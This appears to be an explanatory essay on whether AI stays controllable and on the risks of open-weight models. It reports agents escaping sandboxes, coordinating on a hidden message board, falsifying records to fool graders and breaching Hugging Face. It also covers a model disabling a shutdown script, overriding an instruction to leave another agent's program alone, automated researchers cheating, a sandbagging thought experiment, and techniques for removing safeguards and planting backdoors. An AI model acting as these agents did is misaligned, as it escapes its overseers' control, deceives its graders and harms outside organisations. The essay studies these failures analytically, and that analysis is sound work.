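In July, the agents tried to do something that OpenAI didn't want, which is a failure of aims, and OpenAI's barriers didn't stop them, which is a failure of containment. Either failure can happen without the other. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer where an agent runs its programs. An agent with bad aims does no harm outside a sound sandbox, and one with good aims would stay inside even if somebody had left the sandbox open.

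Containment failed in several places. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning but did not run them on these tests, and it had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to customers. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Staff rebuilt the system where the agents had been leaving messages, which happened to erase the messages, but within days the agents had a new message board. OpenAI's security staff did not notice the suspicious activity until 19 July, about a week after the agents gained control of Hugging Face servers.

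OpenAI has since isolated its sandboxes more thoroughly and now requires that the reasoning of models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above be monitored whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate after studying the incident and improving the monitors' ability to recognise such behaviour, so it may overstate how well they work.

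To correct agents' aims, OpenAI is adding graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. They reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. In the earlier calculation, a reward of 0.5 for stopping at an impossible task would exceed the 0.18 that an agent could expect from cheating. This change seems sensible, but many of the July agents tried to falsify the record of what they had done because they believed that a grader was checking their methods. Graders of this kind have to be hard to fool, or they will reward agents that hide their methods well.

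Agents from other developers have caused similar trouble. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań* links to a report that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken through the safeguards of test environments and acted online without permission. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The misconfiguration was a failure of containment, but the models' aims may also have been at fault.

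In October, Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, had the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 solve a series of maths problems on a simulated computer and warned it that the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The model disabled the script in 39% of trials. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2.56%. The researchers cautioned that this does not show a conscious wish to avoid being switched off and attributed the behaviour to the model's drive to finish the job, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. In another long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free memory, despite being told to leave it alone.

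OpenAI saw an even larger effect from instructions. Giving its model ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Optimists can reasonably cite both results, since a few sentences greatly changed what the models did. But a model that behaves well because of its instructions will behave worse when somebody leaves them out, as OpenAI did in July.

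### Is each generation still more controllable?

Pope's trend still partly holds. Fangcun found that the new DeepSeek model was safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including ones involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* reports that models have begun to recognise when people are testing them. Such results may therefore overstate how well the models behave elsewhere, but there is no sign that models are becoming less obedient in general.

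The evidence from OpenAI's training runs is more damaging to Pope's case. He argued that developers can precisely determine what reward each action earns. But in the run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI's graders rewarded actions that OpenAI would have rejected, and cheating became more common as training went on. He also argued that developers control everything an AI sees. But by July, much of what the agents saw came from other agents, through a channel OpenAI's leaders did not know about. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" on the message board, which the first agent treated as authorisation.

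The danger can also grow even as agents' average behavior improves. Suppose one agent in 10,000 tries to escape its sandbox. A developer will probably see no attempts in a test of 1,000 agents, but should expect about five when running 50,000. In July a single agent started the main message board, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on it during the attack joined in. Testing agents alone would reveal very little about how many would join once others had begun. As developers run more agents on longer tasks, the failure rate has to fall to maintain the same degree of safety, so a model can be more controllable than its predecessor in any one conversation and still cause more trouble.

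### Using AI to repair AI

The best recent evidence for the optimists comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study that let AI agents do alignment research. It covered ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), and paired each with a small open model that exhibited it. The largest of these models had about 7 billion weights. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for ways to train the failure away.

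Each agent read the literature and other agents' results, proposed a method, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result. The agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The rules barred it from copying answers from a stronger model or using the test questions, and another copy of Opus read its code to enforce them.

To distinguish real improvement from apparent improvement, the researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 25% on another scores √(0.64 × 0.25), or 40%. A method that closes the whole gap on one and none on the other scores zero. When agents worked on only one benchmark,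 the improvement did not generalise. Using several different benchmarks reduced this problem, which is much like the one Marks feared from a single flawed judge.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that the researchers selected for further tests also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. Models trained with these methods did better than the original models in almost all audits by Petri, a tool that staged longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They largely kept their general abilities, at least in maths, college-level knowledge and following instructions. About three quarters of the methods used training material that the small model had generated itself. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, the model could apparently already do what the researchers wanted, and training had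 to bring it out.

The agents also did better than people, though the comparison favored them. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the agents' best method overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Cost may matter more in practice, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers received $150.

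The automated researchers sometimes cheated too, and monitoring caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance, but some disguised their cheating to get past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating. Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring.

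The study did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap because OpenAI's agents picked up their bad habits during reinforcement learning. Some failures may also appear only after agents have worked alongside each other for days, as in July, and researchers can't look for fixes to those in 30-minute cycles. The methods work well on failures that people have already identified and learned to measure, and developers should probably use them for those. But before July, OpenAI had no benchmark for whether hundreds of agents would join each other in an attack.

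### Can each generation control the next?

Chen and colleagues also ran a small test of Belrose and Pope's idea that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, and so on indefinitely. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The two models score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, gave Opus an alignment score of 65%. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%.

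That result is remarkable for so little data, and it is direct evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one. But the capability gap between the two models was small, and the early Opus had already received some training relevant to alignment. People had also chosen the ten failures and how to measure them. They might not know which failures to look for in a model far more capable than they are.

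Greenblatt said the generation-by-generation argument works only if each generation of AI passes on alignment to the next. Safeguards that merely make a model safe to use would not be enough. He asked readers to suppose that every AI smarter than people is secretly misaligned and turns against them once its work is extremely hard for them to oversee. The safeguards might hold for the first such generation while its tasks are easy to check. But people might not be able to check its work on aligning the next generation. The model could do that work badly on purpose, and its overseers would believe they had another controllable system.

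Errors could accumulate even without any plot. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on alignment and failures are never corrected, the chance that alignment survives ten generations is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Belrose and Pope could answer that later generations will be better at finding earlier mistakes. That is plausible if the generation doing the checking is aligned, or if people can verify what it finds.

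The July investigation gives some idea of how hard this verification already is. Many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They found no case of it lying but weren't confident they would have detected one. They also thought the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI. They got useful work from a model they had reason to distrust, as Greenblatt's weaker kind of control allows, but had to leave some of their conclusions uncertain.

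Greenblatt was fairly hopeful about using such models. He thought that AI of roughly human ability could speed up safety research enormously because it is fast, cheap and easy to copy. But he warned that preventing a catastrophe from systems one step smarter than people might take the equivalent of the 300 best safety researchers working for 500 years. That is 150,000 years of work, or 50,000 such researchers working for three years. He was somewhat optimistic that this approach could be enough, provided developers could delay the more dangerous systems by one to three years at a critical point.

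Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, objected that other AI systems would be speeding up the development of dangerous AI in the meantime, so a close race would stay close. Greenblatt replied that finding an alignment method that works at any level of ability might take less work than building an uncontrollable AI. Nobody knows whether it does. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because capability research gets easier feedback, while observing the harder alignment failures may require many long and expensive runs. A developer can choose to slow down, as OpenAI did after the July break-in when it paused some of its reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned run on hold for a time, but Greenblatt's estimate calls for a delay of years.

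## Who controls a model once its weights are public?

When OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had broken into another company, it could tighten their sandboxes, monitor more of their reasoning and pause training, because the research model was still on OpenAI's machines. A developer that has published a model's weights can do none of this to the copies other people have downloaded. If gradient descent gives developers as much control as Belrose and Pope think, it should give the people who download the weights about as much.

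### What a jailbreak shows

In 2023 Pope described jailbreaking as a back-and-forth in which developers fine-tune a model to refuse something, users write a more elaborate prompt, and the developers fine-tune again. One popular jailbreak had already reached its eleventh version. Pope observed that the model usually follows whichever technique somebody applied last. In his view, this no more shows that AI is inherently hard to control than a game of ping-pong shows that the ball inherently tends to reverse direction. A commenter on Byrnes's post took the same view, pointing out that a jailbreak needs a person to carry it out.

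Belrose, who thinks a jailbroken chatbot may still be aligned, also warned against making models too hard to manipulate, because they might come to see their users as adversaries. She cited a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that its rules mattered more than not harming the user. Marks, who counts a jailbreak as the developer's failure, set the stricter standard that a model meant never to say anything racist should not do so whatever anyone types.

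Pope, Belrose and Marks are answering different questions. Pope asks whether people can steer AI at all, and jailbreaks suggest that they can. Belrose asks whether the model has bad aims, and a jailbreak is weak evidence of that if the model misbehaves only when somebody tricks it. Marks asks whether the developer can rely on the model while someone else is trying to change its behaviour. A company considering publishing weights needs an answer to Marks's question, because it won't be able to respond to what people do with their copies.

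The back-and-forth Pope describes continues only while the developer hosts the model. Once people have downloaded it, the developer can't retrain their copies, and by Pope's own rule each copy will follow whoever trained it last. Belrose's comparison with an honest assistant who falls for a con artist also stops working. The assistant is still honest after the con, but fine-tuning can take a model that was well aligned with its developer and align it with somebody else. The altered copy may then willingly write fraudulent emails for anyone who asks, without being tricked.

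### The cost of removing a refusal

In the earlier example, fine-tuning raised the probability that a chatbot would refuse to write a fraudulent email from 2% to 90%. In log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), this is a move from −3.9 to 2.2, a distance of 6.1. Anyone who wants to undo it has to move the model the same distance back. They don't have to teach it to write the email, because it learned to do that in pretraining and kept the ability through fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that survive underneath.

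Sensible generalisation probably also makes it easier to remove a model's refusals. If training a model to refuse some requests leads it to refuse similar ones, training it to comply should generalise in the same way, so nobody has to retrain it on everything it used to refuse.

Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model can take little time or money. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone the best safety training within dozens of steps, and that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. In the New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says that removing guardrails was very complicated a year earlier but that now "you can just do it from your phone."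 Schwartz has a commercial interest because he sells protection against such attacks, but Casper and colleagues also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

A model can also lose its refusals without losing much capability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its own open model, gpt-oss, to comply with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

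People can even remove safeguards by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues took models whose training suppressed dangerous biological knowledge and fine-tuned them on ordinary encyclopedia text, the suppression quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore make it less safe without intending to.

### Why filters and patches don't reach a downloaded copy

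Developers of closed models supplement refusals with filters, which are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter. The developer of a hosted model can monitor prompts only because they pass through its machines, and a model running on somebody's own computer doesn't have to send the developer anything.

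A developer can patch or recall a model only if it can replace the version people are using. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after people outside the company found that an update that flattered users also encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say has over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but the old files would still work, and people who liked the fault would have no reason to switch.

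Users can also benefit from this, because someone with a downloaded model can keep the version they trust. OpenAI, by contrast, gave people the bad GPT-4o update without asking them.

If a company misses a dangerous ability in a hosted model, it can still restrict the model later. Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so the developer has to rely much more on the tests it runs beforehand. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites David Krueger, a machine learning professor who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but cannot establish that it is safe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models' growing ability to recognise tests makes this problem worse.

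Some researchers have looked for ways to share a model while keeping some control of it. A developer could keep part of the network on its own servers, tie the model to approved hardware, or encrypt it so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Casper and colleagues treat these as possible stages before a full release, since users can't run the whole model independently. Each method has practical problems. In small models, attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and nobody knows how much harder this is in large ones. Encryption currently works only for models with tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading chatbot.

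### Safeguards meant to survive further training

A safeguard built into publicly released weights must survive attempts to train it away, a property researchers call tamper resistance. One approach simulates these attacks during training and rewards the model for staying safe afterwards. Another, called circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful material disrupts its internal activity but ordinary material does not.

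Developers of these methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but other teams that test the same methods usually get worse results. According to Casper and colleagues, the best tamper resistance confirmed by outside tests lasts only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method out of their comparison because two earlier evaluations had found that it resisted attacks poorly and made models less fluent.

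Part of the problem is that developers train a defence against a narrow range of attacks, and an attacker can choose a different one. Studies also measure success in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, describes the field as having a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation". Its common set of tests should make it harder for a defence to look good just because its developers chose a weak attack.

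People can undo any safeguard with enough data and training, so developers can at most hope to make this require a lot of data and compute. A safeguard that can be undone in several hundred training steps doesn't meet that goal.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by never teaching the model the dangerous material. They removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, and more than 90% of documents passed this check. In one version, a small language model then reviewed the flagged documents intended for late in training, so that harmless biology could stay in. A stricter version skipped this review and removed 8 to 9% of all documents. Filtering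 took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. On a version of the biology test that hid the answer choices, they did no better than chance. They substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the other defences in the study withstood. Training on encyclopedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

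This is a large improvement on several hundred steps, but an attacker could still afford it. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. The attacker would also have to find the right scientific texts. For a novice, that may be harder than paying for the chips, but nobody has established how hard it is.

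Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this at first, but none of the defences worked against fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may not add much. That is less reassuring if the answer is spread across forty papers and the user doesn't know which ones matter. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may be worse at searching for information about it, as a person would be, but they know of no direct test in large models.

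O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology. Unexpectedly, this often raised its score on the dangerous topics. They suspect that the false documents helped the model exploit patterns in the test. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the original multiple-choice test, so they built stricter versions. Even these measure only factual knowledge, and an attacker would need much more than that to make a weapon.

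Filtering appears to work for whole fields of science, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to refuse. It may not work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge. A fraudulent email requires only fluent English and a rough idea of how banks write to their customers, and no developer could remove either from a useful chatbot.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether missing knowledge explains tamper resistance at all. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they argue that what a model contains at release does not determine how quickly it can learn something new.

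A toy case adapted from theirs shows why. A model has one weight, which is also its output, and the answer to a dangerous question is 1. The weight starts at 0. With a step size of 0.1, one dangerous example moves it to 0.1, and 20 harmless examples with a target of 0 then pull it down to about 0.012. Its sign still shows that the answer was 1 and not −1. In a filtered model, which never saw the dangerous example, the weight is exactly 0 and reveals nothing. An attacker then trains each model on the dangerous example until the output is within 0.1 of the answer. Both models need 22 steps at a step size of 0.1 and four at a step size of 0.5, so the speed of learning matters far more here than the trace left by the earlier example.

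Rosati and colleagues then tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rewrote the weights in a way that leaves a model's answers unchanged but affects how quickly it learns, and fine-tuned each version on biology questions for 293 steps.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
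| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the training questions. The slowed unfiltered model did slightly worse on new questions than the original filtered one, even though the slowed model had been trained on all the dangerous documents. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance. The table supports a somewhat weaker conclusion, because the rewritten filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one on new questions. Each figure is an average of only three runs, which varied by several points. The attack was also much shorter than the one in the original study and used test questions instead of scientific papers. Still, a developer can no longer treat the 10,000 steps as a guarantee, since an attacker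 who prepares the model first may need far fewer.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to remove refusals from the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, and then make it better at biology and hacking.

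The model improved considerably in biology, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released version scored 0 because it refused, while the altered version beat the human experts. The altered version remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Overall it did not surpass o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by the outside group SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1, which people could already download.

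The extra training barely improved the model's hacking ability. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The main obstacles were general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too early. The training had no refusals to remove, because the original model had never refused these tasks.

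The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look worse than it was, because OpenAI did not give those models the same hostile training. But a real attacker might do better than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and small datasets, and did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release, though it published its method and results for others to criticise.

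The experiment also included a less encouraging result about filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without this reduction. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because O'Brien and colleagues were trying to keep their model ignorant of the subject and removed far more.

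As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported running this kind of test before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such tests a necessary step and recommends that developers consider the full range of modified versions people might make. That seems right, because testing the released version measures only how the model behaves unmodified. However, OpenAI's reassuring result applies to a 2025 model. Wallace and colleagues themselves expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level, and that safe releases would then need new methods.

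### Copies that somebody else has altered

The person who downloads a model may not control it either. People often get models from someone other than the original developer, such as a third party that has compressed the model to run on a less powerful computer. That third party can weaken the safeguards or add a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model may then follow the user's instructions but also behave in ways the third party chose without the user's knowledge.

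Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a small open model from Alibaba. When the model was running as a coding assistant, the trigger caused it to leak the project's credentials. Separately, researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. A model file can also carry ordinary malware, since one common format can run a program as soon as someone opens the file.

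Since ordinary tests can miss a hidden trigger, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check where a model came from before they examine how it behaves. The original developer can calculate a short fingerprint of the file and sign it with a secret key. The user calculates the fingerprint again after downloading, and a change to even one weight produces a different fingerprint. This check can prove that nobody altered the file after the developer signed it, but not that the developer was honest.

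A signature also stops matching once the user fine-tunes the model, so the user has to keep their own record of what they changed. They become responsible, too, for the filters, monitoring and access limits that a hosting company would otherwise provide. These safeguards can reduce the damage from an undiscovered backdoor. For example, a coding assistant can't leak credentials it has no access to.

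## Does open release help defenders?

Supporters of open release think downloaded models are worth the extra security work, because people can use them to defend themselves in ways a hosted service doesn't allow. They propose three mechanisms, and each needs its own evidence.

With open weights, outsiders can study a model, find its problems and fix them. Good evidence for this would be safety findings that researchers couldn't have made through a hosted service, followed by fixes that reached the models people use. Defenders can also run a model on their own machines and adapt it, for example to search private code for flaws. A count of the flaws they found and repaired with open-weight models is needed to show that this matters. Finally, open release may introduce society to a capability while it is still fairly weak, giving people time to prepare. This argument would be convincing if a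 release had led someone to build a defence that was working before serious attacks began.

### Studying and correcting the model

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. Vetter and colleagues strengthened a single component inside Google's Gemma 3, which made most of the model's answers misaligned, and Rosati and colleagues modified filtered models to learn biology faster. Neither experiment is possible through a chat interface. Casper and colleagues add that DeepSeek's release of its R1 model let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

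Open weights also let researchers repeat an experiment years later. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026) re-examines a method for detecting software flaws. Earlier researchers had tested the method on two hosted models and two open-weight ones. Companies change and withdraw hosted models, often without explaining what they changed, but anyone can still download the same open-weight models to check those results.

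Defenders don't always need published weights, though. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment mainly by fine-tuning GPT-4o, a closed model, and OpenAI's own staff found the "toxic persona" inside it. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer can also give auditors full access to a model before release. Open release adds access for people the developer wouldn't have chosen, including its critics.

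There is less evidence that corrections reach deployed models. Bengio and colleagues report that major developers have begun adopting techniques for making open models harder to misuse, and give OpenAI's gpt-oss as an example. But OpenAI's tests suggested that one of these techniques, filtering biology out of the training data, had little effect on gpt-oss's knowledge of the subject.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* observes that even a good correction reaches products built on an open model only if the people who run them install it. So publishing weights makes some faults easier to find but makes fixes harder to distribute to everyone. Open release may help defenders most when researchers find a fault in an open model that a similar closed model shares, because the closed model's host can fix it there. But attackers can also look for shared faults, and Bengio and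 colleagues mention them in that context.

Hedlin (2026) is more hopeful about delivering safeguards, arguing in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that American developers could spread new ones around the world quickly by building them into their next open models. That might protect most users, who tend to want the newest version, but a fraudster could keep using the old one.

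### Searching for flaws on private machines

Defenders have practical reasons to want their own copy of a model. A bank may not want to send its code to another company, and a hosted model may refuse to help. *Code-Augur* (2026), which describes an AI system for finding software flaws, notes that the guardrails on Anthropic's Claude Fable rule out any security research. A defender with the weights also depends less on a few suppliers.

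The most direct evidence that adapting a model helps comes from PoVGen, a system that confirms a suspected flaw by producing an input that triggers it. PoVGen uses open-weight models that its developers fine-tuned for the job, and according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026), it did substantially worse with general-purpose models. The paper also reports that the system found five previously unreported flaws in four software projects. Two were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside, and three were memory leaks, which waste memory and are usually less serious. However, the tests covered only programs written in C and C++.

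Code-Augur, running on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, found a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL in two and a quarter hours for only $1.39. Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, had already found the same flaw. Code-Augur also records rules that the code must obey, so programmers can check later changes against them.

### Can open models find what Mythos found?

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and it gave access only to selected organisations. Several people then tried to find the same flaws with models that anyone can download.

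One of the best known of these bugs is in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. To check a message, FreeBSD set aside 128 bytes of memory, used 32 for a header, and copied in a credential without checking that it would fit in the remaining 96. If an attacker sent a 400-byte credential, the last 304 bytes would overwrite neighbouring memory, which could let the attacker take over the machine.

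Fort claims in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight cheap models tested, most of them open-weight, spotted this flaw when given the function that contains it. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time. Results varied widely on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b explained the whole flaw and suggested essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had made, while Alibaba's Qwen3 32B called the code robust. Fort works for AISLE, a security company whose business depends on the system around a model mattering more than the model.

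*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that Fort told the models where to look and gave them hints about what to look for. Fort accepts that the tests don't show open models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own. After a reader raised another problem, Fort showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each. In 12 of the 18 trials, the model reported that the repaired code was still vulnerable.

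False alarms matter because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will give its user about 110 reports to read, about 100 of them wrong.

AISLE then built a scanner that searches whole collections of files, and published it. AISLE's *System Over Model* claims that the scanner found the famous FreeBSD flaw even with very small models, along with new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security trainer clearbluejar describes running the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models that each fit on a single consumer graphics card. Google's Gemma 4 31B produced 30 findings, one of which was a real defect. It missed the famous flaw because it hallucinated a length check that the code doesn't contain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b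 flagged the flaw but gave inconsistent verdicts across rounds of checking, so the scanner dropped it.

Both models did better on further attempts. Gemma caught the flaw in all 17 reruns on the file that contains it, and gpt-oss-20b kept it in 11 of 14. An extra step to check whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw cut Gemma's findings from 30 to five. All of this cost about $12. But clearbluejar knew which file to rescan. A defender looking for an unknown flaw would have to repeat the scan on every file and deal with the false alarms from each.

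A more controlled comparison was less favourable to open models. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos, without describing the flaws, and allowed three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 identified the right flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, and a Claude model did so once. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 made 21 suggestions, none right. In Fort's test, Kimi K2 had recognised the FreeBSD flaw in a single function, but here it did not find it in almost 3,000 lines.

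The result is weak evidence about the newest open models, because the version of Kimi K2 tested was a preview from July 2025. David and Gervais call the Claude model Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they give belongs to a Claude model from May 2025, so it is unclear which one they tested. Kimi K2's attempts cost $3.50 in total, compared with about $61 for GPT-5.5, so a defender could afford many more attempts with Kimi K2 if somebody had time to check the suggestions.

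These tests make it plausible that open-weight models help defenders who can build a good system around them. The tests don't measure repairs, which are what make users safer. AISLE says it has found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, and Fort quotes OpenSSL's chief technology officer praising the company's reports and its help with repairs. But AISLE used a range of models for this work, including Anthropic's, so its record doesn't show how much open-weight models contributed.

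### When publication favours defence

A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge which side gains more from published knowledge. Attackers gain little from publication if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Defenders gain a lot if the knowledge is new to them and leads to a fix that they can get to everyone who needs it.

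Publishing a software flaw often passes this test. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Researchers commonly give the software's maker about 90 days to prepare a patch before publishing the details.

Biology is much less favourable to defenders than software. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV after decades of work, so publishing a way to make a similarly difficult virus would help attackers far more than defenders. Even when a vaccine is possible, people have to develop, test and manufacture it, then persuade others to take it, whereas a software patch costs almost nothing to copy. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Defences do exist, such as stockpiles of medicine and checks by companies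 that make DNA to order, but they don't require giving the public a model that can design pathogens. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about nuclear weapons, noting that centrifuge blueprints don't help people build better bunkers.

Many other harms from AI are hard to patch. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and no update can change that. Software to detect synthetic voices might help, but somebody would have to monitor calls and deal with the genuine callers it flagged by mistake. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will do more to increase misuse than to prevent it. They add that the defenders are often large technology companies, which could probably have made the published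 discoveries themselves.

They were writing before language models could find serious software flaws. For a model that can, the comparison with software is only partly reassuring. Defenders can patch each flaw the model finds, but publishing the model also lets attackers find many flaws that nobody has patched yet. Publishing a single flaw after a 90-day delay, by contrast, gives defenders time to patch it first. The case for publishing a flaw therefore doesn't apply to publishing the model, unless defenders get to use the model first.

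### Time to prepare

The idea that release gives society a useful warning goes back at least to 2019. That year, OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. A team at the University of Washington instead published the code for Grover, a model it had built to write fake news, so that others could study the threat and prepare defences.

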